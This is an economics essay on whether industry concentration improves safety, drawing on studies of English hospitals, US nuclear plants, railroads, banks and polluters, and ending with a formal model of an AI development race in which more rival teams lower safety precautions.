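England's National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge. In 1991 the government separated the local authorities that paid for hospital care from the hospitals that provided it, and hospitals began to compete for the authorities' contracts. The authorities negotiated prices with the hospitals but had very little information about quality. The government promoted competition until 1995, then played it down, and discouraged it after 1997.

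Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, used these changes to compare hospitals with many rivals and those with few. According to a summary of the 2003 version of their paper, they measured competition in three ways, each related to the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. Hospitals that faced more competition had higher death rates after heart attacks but shorter waiting times. Buyers could see how long patients waited but couldn't easily compare death rates, so hospitals may have moved money from emergency care to reducing waiting lists. Earlier estimates for the same period suggest that the effect on deaths was small, with a move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition raising the death rate by about a fifth of the typical variation between hospitals.

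The government reintroduced competition in 2006 under different rules. Family doctors had to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals for planned treatment. Fixed national prices replaced negotiated ones for nearly all hospital care, so hospitals earned more if they attracted more patients but couldn't attract them by charging less. Patients and their doctors could compare waiting times when booking, and from 2007 they could also check death and infection rates on a public website.

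These rules applied everywhere in England, so there were no unaffected hospitals to compare against. Cooper and colleagues compared areas where patients had several hospitals within reach with areas where they had little real choice. They measured concentration around each family doctor's practice, using planned operations such as hip replacements. Before the reform, heart-attack mortality was falling at about the same rate in both. From mid-2006, it fell 0.31 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation of extra competition. Their coefficients imply that mortality would fall about 0.4 points a year faster in an area with two hospitals of equal size than in one with a monopoly.

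*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) used predicted shares, as Kessler and McClellan had, and compared each hospital's results in 2003 and 2007. A 10% lower HHI was associated with a 2.46% lower death rate from heart attacks, or about a third of a percentage point, and a 0.7% lower death rate from all causes. Patients also went home sooner, and hospital spending did not rise detectably. The final version, published in 2013, put the benefit at about $479 million a year, assuming each year of life saved is worth $100,000, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016).

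| | 1990s reform | 2006 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the hospital | Mainly local authorities, through bulk contracts | Patients, with their doctors |
| Prices | Negotiated | Fixed nationally |
| Information on quality | Very little | Waiting times, later also death and infection rates |
| Heart-attack deaths where competition was stronger | Higher | Lower |
| Waiting times where competition was stronger | Shorter | No detectable difference |

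The effect of competition therefore depended on whether hospitals competed on price or on quality that patients and doctors could see. On these estimates, concentration would have protected heart-attack patients under the 1990s rules and harmed them under the 2006 rules. The 2006 result matches what the Dorfman–Steiner condition predicts when a regulator sets the price above cost. The 1990s result resembles the finding that hospital data breaches were more common where competition was stronger.

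Besides the changes in prices and information between the two periods, the NHS had much more money by 2006, and successful hospitals could keep their surpluses. Each study compares places under the same national policy, so these other changes don't distort its results within a period. But nobody tested fixed prices and better information separately.

### Did competition cause the improvement after 2006?

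The studies of the 2006 reform were controversial. In a commentary published by the Health Foundation, a British charity, one critic objected that the studies relied on routine hospital records. The researchers had to assume that these records identified heart attacks correctly and that their own adjustments removed the effect of differences in how ill patients were. The critic thought competition had a marginal benefit at best.

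Gaynor and colleagues had tested some of these points. Adjusting for patients' other illnesses barely changed their results. They left this adjustment out of their main estimates because the new payment system gave hospitals a reason to record more illnesses, which would make their patients look sicker. They also found that competition reduced heart-attack deaths when they counted deaths after discharge, so hospitals weren't improving their figures by discharging people who were about to die. Errors in the records could still bias the results if they changed more in competitive areas after 2006.

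Another possibility is that city hospitals, which usually have more rivals, improved for other reasons. If a better heart-attack treatment reached them first, for example, competition could appear to save lives when it had no effect. Three results make this less likely:

- Gaynor and colleagues found no effect of concentration when they repeated their comparison for 2001 and 2003, before the reform.
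- Competition was also linked to fewer deaths from causes other than heart attacks.
- Adjusting for local wages and ambulance response times made little difference.

None of these tests fully rules out a change that helped city hospitals at about the same time as the reform. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Gaynor and colleagues included hospitals that treated few heart attacks and gave them less weight, the estimate fell by about 45%, though it remained statistically significant. Their data cover only one full year after the reform.

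Even if the results are right, they apply mainly to competition between public hospitals. A critic argued in Tax Research UK's *Does that new research really show competition works in the health service* (2012) that later work by Cooper's group gave little support for the government's proposal to extend competition to private hospitals.

### When the fixed price is too low

The Dorfman–Steiner prediction reverses if the fixed price is below the cost of treating another patient. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, a 2024 systematic review, describes a study by Moscelli and others of planned operations after the 2006 reform. Public hospitals that faced more competition gave worse care to hip and knee replacement patients, who also waited longer. The researchers found no effect for heart bypass surgery, and they attributed the difference to the national price,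 which left hospitals with larger losses on hip and knee replacements. The same reform reduced deaths from heart attacks and broken hips where hospitals had more rivals.

The evidence on bypass surgery is mixed. Gaynor, Propper and Seiler report in *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality* that the reform saved the lives of bypass patients by giving patients and their doctors more freedom to choose better hospitals. Patients can benefit this way even if no hospital improves, as long as the better ones have room for them.

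Low prices may also explain an American result that contradicts Kessler and McClellan. Gowrisankaran and Town studied the Los Angeles area with a similar method and found that competition for Medicare patients raised deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia. Competition for patients whose private insurers bargained with hospitals reduced those deaths, according to *Ways to Improve Hospital Quality*. Cooper and colleagues report that Gowrisankaran and Town thought Medicare was paying Californian hospitals too little for treating heart attacks. Another study found that cuts in Medicare payments raised mortality, particularly in competitive markets.

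### What this implies for mergers

The United States had more than 1,000 hospital mergers between 2000 and 2020, among about 5,000 hospitals. The Federal Trade Commission acted to block only 13, according to Brot-Goldberg, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Hospital consolidation and rising health care prices lead to job losses*.

Kessler and McClellan used their estimates to predict the effects of two mergers that the commission challenged in 1994 and that never went ahead. One would have combined the only two general hospitals in Port Huron, Michigan, and moved all ten of the nearest postal areas into the most concentrated quarter of the country. They predicted that it would have raised one-year mortality after a heart attack by about 1 percentage point and spending by about 4%. The other merger, in Lee County, Florida, would have left the surrounding areas less concentrated than those around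 Port Huron, and they predicted no significant effect on deaths or spending.

These predictions assume that a merger changes only concentration. But a merged hospital may also treat more patients with the same condition, which tends to improve results, or close surplus beds. Kessler and McClellan found that each extra hospital bed per heart-attack patient in an area was associated with mortality about 0.4 percentage points higher. If that relationship is causal, closing beds could offset some of the harm from a merger. In Port Huron, though, offsetting the whole predicted increase in deaths would have required closing about 2.4 beds per heart-attack patient, and the national average in 1994 was only 2.9.

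## Nuclear plants and railroads after consolidation

A badly run hospital mostly harms its own patients, but a nuclear plant or a freight train can also harm neighbours who aren't its owner's customers. In the United States, both industries became more concentrated after the government loosened its control of prices, and both became safer by most available measures. Railroads merged and faced fewer rail competitors, whereas nuclear plants passed to a smaller group of owners who faced more competition than the previous owners had.

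### From local utilities to nuclear fleets

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned every commercial reactor in the country, and most ran only one or two. Each utility had a local monopoly, and state regulators set its prices to cover its costs plus a return on its investments. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) notes that a monopoly under such rules may neglect its plant, because its profit depends on how much capital it has invested and not on how well it runs the plant. When a reactor broke down, the utility ran more expensive plants instead, and its customers paid the difference.

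Many states then created wholesale markets in which power plants compete to sell electricity, and encouraged utilities to give up their plants. Between 1999 and 2007, 48 of the 103 reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. By 2009, three of these companies, Entergy, Exelon and NextEra, ran about a third of US nuclear capacity. The average reactor's operator ran more than six other reactors, up from fewer than three before the sales.

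Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, compared sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales. Relative to the unsold reactors, output at the sold ones rose by about 10% of capacity, mainly because they spent fewer days shut down. States usually decided on sales for all their reactors at once, so buyers couldn't pick only the plants that were already improving. Several of the sold reactors had stood idle for a year or more in the late 1990s, which made the later improvement look larger, but the researchers still found a substantial gain when they left out those shutdowns.

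In a June 2011 draft, Davis and Wolfram also separated the effect of the sale from that of belonging to a larger fleet. Each additional reactor run by the same company was associated with a gain of about half a percentage point. The average fleet grew by just over three reactors, which would explain about 1.5 points, while the sale itself was associated with a gain of roughly 8 points. The fleet effect was not statistically significant in the main comparison, but it was larger and significant among reactors that stayed with utilities. Specialist operators therefore probably run plants better, but most of the gain seems to have come from making owners bear the cost of shutdowns.

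### Safety at the plants that changed owners

Each extra hour of operation was worth about $120,000 to a typical two-reactor plant, so a ten-day shutdown cost its new owner about $29 million. This gave owners a strong reason to prevent breakdowns, but also a reason to put off any inspection that required a shutdown. Theory therefore doesn't predict whether the sales would make plants safer.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, again compared sold and unsold reactors, using four measures of safety:

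- initiating events, which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction
- fires
- the regulator's enforcement actions for more serious violations
- workers' exposure to radiation

All four improved at the sold plants relative to the others, even though the sold reactors ran for more hours. But the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. In their draft, Davis and Wolfram estimated that automatic emergency shutdowns fell by about 30% after a sale. That estimate just misses significance at the 5% level, but it makes an increase of more than about 5%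 unlikely. The evidence that the sales did no visible harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved safety.

Event counts can also depend on how honestly managers report. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear plants improved compliance with reporting rules but did not affect how much care managers took. This is less of a problem for emergency shutdowns, which are hard to hide because the plant stops producing power.

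### Small events and the risk of a meltdown

Meltdowns are too rare for researchers to measure the effect on them directly. At an assumed risk of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, 48 reactors would have about 0.05 meltdowns in a decade. Hausman assumes that plants with more minor events also have a higher risk of disaster. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* partly supports this, noting that small incidents often reveal conditions that can lead to serious accidents. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl began inside the plant, and human error made them worse. A plant with fewer malfunctions is probably less likely to have an accident like those. But the Fukushima disaster began with an earthquake and a tsunami, and having few fires or shutdowns is not evidence that a plant can withstand a flood.

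The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident without a dramatic event to warn anyone. Its operator, FirstEnergy, was formed by a 1997 merger and ran several reactors. In late 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the delay. Fewer shutdowns can therefore mean either better maintenance or postponed inspections.

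Hausman warns that her result depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, because owners would not have to pay the full cost of a catastrophe. She also thinks the result might not hold at a plant that is about to close, where the owner has few future profits to protect. This fits Klein and Leffler's argument about reputation, although here the owner fears a shutdown rather than losing customers.

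### Inspection by other operators

After Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear companies realised that an accident at one plant could bring stricter rules and public opposition to all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. INPO inspects and rates each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies. The ratings aren't public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

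Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) found that peer pressure through INPO worked partly because the NRC's authority backed it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left.

INPO worked even though more than forty utilities had reactors in operation or under construction in the early 1980s. The lack of competition between them probably helped, because a utility with a local monopoly lost no customers by telling another how to prevent a breakdown. But INPO survived the creation of wholesale markets, in which some of its members compete. Even in those markets, a reactor owner gains little from another owner's poor maintenance and could lose a great deal if the other has an accident.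 The threat of a shared penalty and a regulator with the power to close plants seem to matter more than the number of members. This is also relevant to proposals for shared oversight among AI companies.

### Paying for another company's accident

The Price-Anderson Act gives operators a direct financial stake in one another's safety. Each plant site must currently carry $500 million in private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all U.S. reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor over several years. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total roughly $16 billion. The total was about $660 million when *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) examined the law's effect on safety incentives.

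This arrangement works with any number of owners, but concentration gives each of them a larger stake. A company with one reactor would pay about 1% of the shared contributions after an accident anywhere. A company with 20 would pay about 21%, or $3.3 billion, so it has much more reason to worry about how others run their plants.

The rule also has a drawback: a company that causes an accident pays no more per reactor into the shared fund than companies that did nothing wrong. It would still lose its own reactor, which is a heavy penalty. But the law limits what operators owe to outsiders, however large the harm, and having fewer owners would not raise that limit. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, nearly twelve times the American limit.

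### Forty years of railroad accidents

By the 1970s, American railroads had lost much of their freight to trucks, and federal rules made it hard for them to change prices or close unprofitable lines. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 removed most of these restrictions, and a wave of mergers followed. Union Pacific and BNSF now dominate in the West, and CSX and Norfolk Southern in the East.

Shashoua, Sridhar and Mittal, in *Safety in Numbers?*, studied nearly 200,000 railroad accidents from 1975 to 2016. They treated each state as a market and related its quarterly accidents to its HHI. They adjusted for mileage, the number of railroads, local employment, lasting differences between states, and changes that affected a whole region in a given year. A 1% higher HHI was associated with about 0.4% fewer accidents. A 2,000-point rise was associated with about one fewer accident per state each quarter,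 compared with an average of 18.

The researchers suggest that railroads in concentrated markets invest more in track and equipment, need fewer employee hours and transfer fewer cars to other companies. Transfers could plausibly cause accidents because workers have to uncouple cars, sort them in a yard and attach them to another train. They estimate that capital spending explains 67% of the effect of concentration, employee hours 78% and transfers 68%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because they tested each explanation separately. The tests also leave out the adjustment for changes over time, so anything that rose or fell as railroads became safer could appear to explain the improvement.

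The main result has weaknesses too. The researchers knew how far each railroad's trains had travelled nationally, but not in each state, so they divided the mileage equally among the states where it operated. A railroad with most of its traffic in Texas and a short line in Oklahoma would count equally in both. Using each state's population instead gave a similar but less precise result. When they included only the largest railroads, known as Class I, a higher HHI was associated with more accidents. They consider this misleading because the model also included the number of Class I railroads, which is closely related to concentration. They found no significant link between concentration and fatal accidents.

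The national figures don't follow the number of large railroads closely either. The accident rates below are calculated from the mileage and accident counts that Shashoua and colleagues report.

| Year | Class I railroads | Accidents | Accidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 80 | 12,152 | 16.3 |
| 1980 | 41 | 10,234 | 14.9 |
| 1990 | 18 | 3,551 | 6.2 |
| 2000 | 9 | 3,591 | 5.2 |
| 2010 | 9 | 2,449 | 3.7 |
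| 2015 | 8 | 2,407 | 3.5 |

The rate fell by 16% in the 1990s, when the number of Class I railroads halved, and by 29% in the next decade, when the number stayed the same. The largest improvement came in the 1980s, when railroads were merging but had also gained the freedom to set prices and abandon poor track. Some railroads left Class I because the government raised the revenue threshold, not because they merged. Earlier studies by Golbe and Savage linked railroads' weak finances to more accidents, so higher profits may have improved safety, whether they came from mergers or from the freedom to set prices.

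### East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Several carried hazardous chemicals, and about 2,000 people had to leave their homes. Three days later, responders burned vinyl chloride from five tank cars because they feared an explosion. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the burn was unnecessary.

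A trackside detector about 20 miles before the town had measured the bearing at 103°F above the air temperature, too low for Norfolk Southern's rules to require a stop. The next detector measured 253°F, but the bearing failed before the crew could stop the train. Detectors spaced closer together might have caught the problem in time, but no federal rule set a maximum distance between them. Norfolk Southern could have afforded more detectors. In 2022 it spent about $1.9 billion on capital projects and $3.1 billion on buying back its own shares. As with Boeing, having money for precautions didn't ensure that it would spend enough on the right one.

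An accident count doesn't measure how severe each accident was. In the federal data, the Norfolk Southern derailment counts as one accident, just like a minor derailment in a yard, and the reported damage excludes the cost of cleaning up chemicals. The company agreed to pay $600 million to residents and businesses and more than $300 million in a settlement with the federal government. One derailment can't refute a study of 200,000 accidents, but the study could have found an improvement even if consolidation made a chemical disaster slightly more likely, as long as it also prevented many minor derailments.

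### The proposed coast-to-coast railroad

In July 2025 Union Pacific agreed to buy Norfolk Southern for about $85 billion, which would create the first coast-to-coast railroad in the United States. Rules from 2001 require a merger of this size to enhance competition, not merely preserve it. In January 2026 the Surface Transportation Board, which reviews railroad mergers, rejected the application as incomplete, partly because it lacked projections of the merged company's market shares. The companies said they would file again by 30 April. The law allows about 16 months from filing to a final decision, so the review could last well into 2027.

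The two networks meet near the Mississippi but overlap very little, so the merger could reduce transfers without removing a competitor on most routes. Suppose the West and the East each have two railroads, all four the same size. Merging one from each region would raise the national HHI from 2,500 to 3,750, but shippers in each region would still have two railroads. Merging the two western railroads would raise the index by the same amount, but it would leave western shippers with only one railroad and do little to reduce transfers between West and East.

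Nuclear fleets show the same difference between scale and market power. A company with many reactors can train its own refuelling crews and spread good practices between plants. Ten companies with about ten reactors each could all do this and still compete to sell electricity.

Companies can also get some of these benefits without merging. In August 2025, BNSF and CSX announced joint services that carry containers between the West and the East. In nuclear power, however, Exelon told New Jersey regulators in 2005 that a contract to operate another company's reactors gave it too little reward and control to bring them up to its own standard. Exelon was seeking approval to merge with that company, so it had a reason to argue that a contract was not enough.

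Combining two rail networks carries risks, even if the result is eventually safer. Union Pacific bought Southern Pacific in 1996, and by the following summer its lines were badly congested. A series of collisions killed several people, and federal inspectors found exhausted crews and serious failures in training and supervision. Before large railroads merge, regulators now require them to explain how they will combine their operations safely.

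## Banks and polluters: harm that falls on outsiders

A derailed train or a leaking chemical plant mostly harms people nearby, but a bank failure can harm people in other countries who have never dealt with the bank. For much of the twentieth century, governments tried to prevent such failures by limiting competition. They restricted new banks, capped interest on deposits and decided where banks could open branches. Economists still disagree about whether this made banks safer.

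### Why a bank's owners can gain from risk

Banks lend mostly borrowed money. Suppose a bank has made $100 billion of loans with $92 billion from depositors and other lenders and $8 billion from its owners. If it loses $20 billion, the owners lose their $8 billion and others bear the remaining $12 billion, because limited liability protects the owners' other wealth. The bank is a judgment-proof firm whenever its losses exceed its capital. Uninsured depositors might demand more interest from a risky bank, but insured depositors have no reason to. If the insurer charges every bank the same premium, it doesn't penalise risk either.

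The losses also spread. A failed bank may not repay other banks, and when it sells assets in a hurry, it pushes down the value of similar assets elsewhere. Depositors at healthy banks may panic, and businesses that lose their lender may cut jobs. The public often covers part of the losses, as when the collapse of the American savings and loan industry in the 1980s and early 1990s cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

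Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why US deposit insurance had worked well for about fifty years and then ran into trouble in the early 1980s. He argued that growing competition had reduced banks' charter value, which is the value of the future profits a banking licence brings, and that banks with less to lose took more risk and held less capital. Keeley tested this on 85 large bank holding companies, using data from 1970 to 1986. Those with a higher market value relative to their accounting value held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, whose owners could lose money if the bank failed. Good management could also explain this, since it makes a bank both valuable and safe.

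Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) developed the argument into a model that resembles Klein and Leffler's account of reputation. A bank gambles if

extra profit this year > chance of failure × value of future profits.

In a simplified example, a bank has $100 of insured deposits and no capital. Safe loans repay $106. Risky loans have an 80% chance of repaying $112 and otherwise repay $60, for an average of only $101.60. The table shows how the bank's choice depends on the interest it pays depositors.

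| | Deposits cost 2% | Deposits cost 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from safe loans | $4 | $1 |
| Expected profit from risky loans | $8 | $5.60 |
| Extra profit this year from gambling | $4 | $4.60 |
| Value of future safe profits, at 10% interest | $40 | $10 |
| Expected loss of future profits from gambling | $8 | $2 |
| More profitable choice | Safe loans | Risky loans |

Competition for deposits barely changes the immediate gain from gambling, but it removes three-quarters of the future profit that gave the bank a reason to be careful. At the higher rate, the insurer can expect to lose $9 a year on a bank that gambles, almost twice what the owners gain.

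Regulators usually respond by requiring owners to put up more capital. Hellmann and colleagues pointed out that this has two opposing effects. Owners have more of their own money at stake, but capital is expensive, so the requirement also reduces future profits. They therefore favoured combining capital requirements with a cap on deposit rates.

### Expensive loans and riskier borrowers

Boyd and De Nicolò (2005) objected that this theory assumes that banks directly choose the risk of their loans. In practice, borrowers choose how much risk to take with the money, and the loan rate affects their choice. Banks with market power charge higher rates, which can lead borrowers to take more risk.

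Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. One has a 90% chance of paying $130, and the other has a 75% chance of paying $134. If the project fails, it pays nothing and the owner defaults. At a loan rate of 6%, the safer project gives the owner an expected profit of $21.60 and the riskier one $21. At 14%, the figures are $14.40 and $15, so the owner switches to the riskier project and the chance of default rises from 10% to 25%. Competition between banks would lower the loan rate and make the borrower safer.

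But lower loan rates also reduce what the bank earns from customers who repay, and that income covers its losses on those who don't. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, added this effect. Suppose a bank without capital pays 3% on deposits and recovers half the principal of a failed loan. It can survive a default rate of nearly 12% if it charges 10% on loans, but only about 5% if it charges 6%. Competition makes the bank safer only if it reduces defaults by enough to make up for the lost income.

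Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that the two effects generally produce a U-shaped relationship between the number of banks and the risk of bank failure. As banks enter a monopoly market, the risk first falls because borrowers become safer, then rises because margins become too thin. This result depends on defaults being only partly correlated. If all borrowers defaulted together, a bank would have no income from repaid loans to cover its losses, and only Boyd and De Nicolò's effect would remain.

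### Banking crises in 69 countries

Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006), in *Bank concentration, competition, and crises*, compared 69 countries from 1980 to 1997, a sample that included 47 banking crises. They measured concentration as the three largest banks' share of all bank assets. They separately measured restrictions on competition, including limits on new banks and on the kinds of business banks could do.

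Crises were less likely in countries with more concentrated banking systems, but more likely where rules and institutions held back competition. Barth, Caprio and Levine (2004) also found that crises were more likely in countries with higher barriers to new banks. Under Keeley's theory, such restrictions should make crises less likely, because they protect profits and so make banks more careful. Concentration must therefore have been associated with stability for some reason other than weak competition. Large banks may spread their loans over more regions and industries, for example, or supervisors may find it easier to watch a few banks than hundreds.

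Neither comparison establishes cause. Countries that restrict new banks may also have corrupt supervisors or governments that direct loans to their friends. Beck and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, but with only 47 crises, it is hard to separate their effects. They also averaged concentration over 1988–97, so for crises in the early 1980s they used concentration measured after the crisis. The study ends before some of the world's largest banks reached their 2008 size.

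### When US states let in outside banks

For most of the twentieth century, US states did not allow banks from other states to set up subsidiaries. They removed these barriers at different times, often for only a few states at once. California admitted banks from Arizona and Oregon in 1987, for instance, and from Nevada in 1989. A federal law removed the remaining barriers in 1995.

Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, used these reforms to study 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. They assumed that a bank faces more competition from nearby states, so opening California to Arizona banks affects banks in San Diego more than those in San Francisco. This let them compare banks in the same state and year, which rules out a state recession as the explanation. They also found no sign that riskier banking led a state to admit out-of-state banks sooner.

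Banks that faced more competition became riskier, judging by how much their share prices moved from day to day. Jiang and colleagues estimate that moving a bank from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition would raise this measure by 48%, or about 62% when their logarithmic estimate is converted exactly. Profits would fall by the equivalent of 0.5% of assets, and charter value by 44%. Banks facing more competition also earned more from activities other than lending and were more likely to lend to new customers, whom they knew less well. These findings fit Keeley's account.

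The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Jiang and colleagues define charter value as the market value of a bank's assets relative to their accounting value. A bank that borrows 92% of its money would lose all its capital if its assets fell by 8%, so a fall near 44% is implausible. Part of the problem may be that the percentiles come from all states and years, while the estimates rely on differences between banks in one state and year, which are probably much smaller. In the published version of the paper, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023) again concluded that competition materially increases risk.

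A bank's share price can also be volatile without the bank failing. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found that banks had fewer bad loans after states removed barriers, which suggests that they became safer in at least one respect. Competition also seems to have made banks' accounts more reliable. Jiang and colleagues found that managers did less to adjust reported profits through loan-loss provisions, the money a bank sets aside for bad loans. That would help investors and supervisors notice trouble earlier.

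This is some of the best evidence that competition can make firms take more risk, but it doesn't show that concentration makes them safer. When Jiang and colleagues replaced their measure of competition with an HHI for each state, they found no significant link with risk. Jayaratne and Strahan found that removing barriers raised concentration, probably because efficient banks expanded and bought weaker ones. Competition and concentration rose together, so a merger regulator can't simply use these estimates to conclude that a merger would reduce risk.

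### Banks that expect a rescue

A bank can become so large that the government is afraid to let it fail. Its lenders then expect to get their money back even if the bank takes large risks, so they charge less interest and monitor its investments less closely. A merger that creates such a bank may raise its profits and its charter value, but it also shifts more of the losses to the public.

The events of 2008 gave lenders good reason to expect rescues. In March the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. In September the government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, which set off a panic so severe that the government rescued the insurer AIG within days. In October the Treasury committed $125 billion to nine of the largest banks. But regulators closed 465 banks between 2008 and 2012, most of them small.

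Baker and McArthur (2009) found that US banks with more than $100 billion of assets paid less for funds than smaller banks did. The gap averaged 0.29 percentage points in 2000–2007 and 0.78 points from late 2008 to mid-2009, after the rescues. The increase of 0.49 points would save a bank with $1 trillion of debt $4.9 billion a year. Lenders also want easily traded debt in a crisis, which may explain some of the increase. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office found that the large banks' advantage had probably shrunk or reversed, after new laws required them to hold more capital and plan for their own failure.

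A rescue doesn't always protect a bank's owners. Citigroup received $45 billion from the government, yet its shares lost more than 90% of their value between 2007 and early 2009. This weakens the idea that the prospect of rescue alone explains reckless lending, although owners who expect their bank to borrow cheaply in good years may still accept the risk.

Concentrated banking systems fared very differently in the 2008 financial crisis. Canada's six dominant banks all survived, although the government helped by buying mortgages from them. Iceland's three dominant banks, whose combined assets were many times the country's annual output, collapsed within about a week. Canada had stricter supervision, and its banks relied less on borrowing abroad.

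The bank failures of 2023 showed that a bank doesn't have to be one of the largest to receive government help. Silicon Valley Bank was about the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day. Deposit insurance covered only $250,000 per customer, and more than 90% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Because the government feared runs on other banks, it guaranteed all deposits there and at Signature Bank, which failed two days later, but it did not protect the banks' owners. The deposit insurer first estimated the cost of covering the uninsured deposits at about $16 billion and charged it to other banks, mainly large ones.

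A Federal Reserve review blamed the bank's managers and the Fed's own supervisors, who had found weaknesses but acted too slowly. Competition played little obvious part in the failure. But the rescues increased concentration. JPMorgan Chase, already the largest US bank, bought First Republic after it failed in May. In Switzerland, UBS took over Credit Suisse with government support, leaving the country with one global bank. Its assets were about twice Switzerland's annual output, which makes it even harder to let the bank fail.

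### Toxic releases from factories

Pollution harms outsiders more directly, as DuPont's did, and no insurer has to compensate them automatically. In theory, competing firms have no reason to reduce it unless a regulator or court makes them pay. Yet Simon and Prince (2016), in *The effect of competition on toxic pollution releases*, found less pollution per facility where competition was stronger. They used five years of data on thousands of US facilities in hundreds of industries. Each percentage-point fall in the HHI was associated with nearly 2% fewer toxic releases per facility.

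A percentage point is 100 points on the 10,000-point scale. Going from five equal firms to four would therefore mean roughly 10% more releases from each plant, if the relationship held for such a large change. To interpret this, it helps to separate two parts:

releases per plant = output per plant × releases per unit of output.

Competition could reduce a plant's releases by lowering its output, in which case other plants may pollute more, or by making production cleaner. Suppose ten equal firms with one plant each replace five, and total output stays the same. Each plant would produce and release half as much, with no improvement in technology. The HHI would fall by ten percentage points, and the estimate implies that a fall of that size reduces releases per plant by only about 18%. Lower output could therefore account for the whole effect.

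Total pollution matters more to the people who live with it than pollution per facility. Simon and Prince found no evidence that competition increased the total. This is reassuring, but it fits two explanations: competition may have merely divided production among more plants, or it may have led to cleaner production that offset higher output. The facility estimate alone doesn't support breaking up a concentrated industry to protect its neighbours.

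Electricity provides evidence in the other direction. In *Do Oligopolists Pollute Less?*, Erin Mansur studied the market that covered Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland when it opened to competitive pricing in 1999. Firms with market power could raise prices by holding back output, and their emissions fell by about 20% relative to other firms and to their own past emissions. New pollution rules took effect the same year, so market power may not explain all of the fall. Any part that was due to market power came with higher prices for customers.

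How a company makes its products may matter more than which kind of market it is in. *Competition, Chromium, and Contracts* examined companies that bid for US government contracts and handle chromium, a toxic metal. Competition for the contracts had a negligible effect on their overall releases. Contractors that built chromium into their products released more chromium waste than those that used it only in other ways.

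## AI developers: models of a race and conduct in 2025 and 2026

No two leading AI developers have merged, so researchers can't compare their conduct before and after a merger, as they did with hospitals and nuclear plants. Economists have instead built models of a race to develop advanced AI. Most of these models imply that a developer without rivals would be more careful than one with rivals. Mergers would do something closer to cutting the number of rivals from five to two, and the models differ on whether that would make developers more careful.

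### Why race models disagree about the number of rivals

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If its safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

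Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of d. The two effects balance when

s = µ / (e × n),

so each team takes less care when there are more teams. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1, which means that losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

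| What teams know | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

More teams can also make the race safer if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

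In the first row, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams (e × n), so halving either one reduces the risk equally. The model also assumes that the only drawback of precautions is that they slow development, and that full precautions remove all risk. A lone developer is therefore safe by assumption, but a real monopolist would still have reason to cut precautions to save money and start earning sooner.

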